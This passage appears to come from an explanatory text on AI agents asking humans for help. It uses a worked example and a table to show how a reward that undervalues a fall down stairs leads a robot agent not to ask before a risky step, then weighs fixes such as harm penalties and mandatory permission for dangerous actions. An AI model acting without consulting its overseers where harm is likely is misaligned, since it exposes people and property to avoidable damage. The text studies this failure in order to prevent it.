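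Suppose the time someone spends answering a question is valued at 0.1. At an ordinary junction, the agent has a 30% chance of a wrong turn that wastes 10 steps, a loss of 0.2 on the grid. The answer is worth $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$, so the agent shouldn't ask. At the top of a staircase, it has a 2% chance of falling and doing damage valued at 50. An answer that prevents the fall is worth $0.02 \times 50 = 1$, so the agent should ask. But if the reward records a fall only as a failed task, with a loss of 1, the answer appears to be worth only 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 needed to justify asking.

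| | Ordinary junction | Top of the stairs |
|---|---|---|
| True value of an answer | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Value according to the reward | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Should the agent ask at a price of 0.1? | No | Yes |
| Does it ask at 0.1? | No | No |
| Does it ask at 0.01? | Yes | Yes |

If the penalty for asking is low enough that this agent asks for help at the stairs, the agent also asks needless questions at the junction.

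One remedy is to include the damage in the reward. With a penalty of 50 for a fall, a penalty of 0.1 for asking works in both places. The designer then has to set a penalty for every serious kind of harm, and the agent has to learn about a 2% risk from accidents that rarely happen in training, if the simulator includes them at all.

Another remedy is to set different rules for different situations. The agent can be penalised for asking about harmless doubts but not for asking in unfamiliar or dangerous places. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues already ask freely in unfamiliar situations. For actions such as going down stairs or handling a knife, a designer can also require the agent to get permission, whatever it expects to gain. This rule gives a person authority that the agent would not have learned to accept from rewards for finding mugs. However, the designer has to list the dangerous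 actions in advance, and the agent has to recognise hazards such as staircases when it reaches them.
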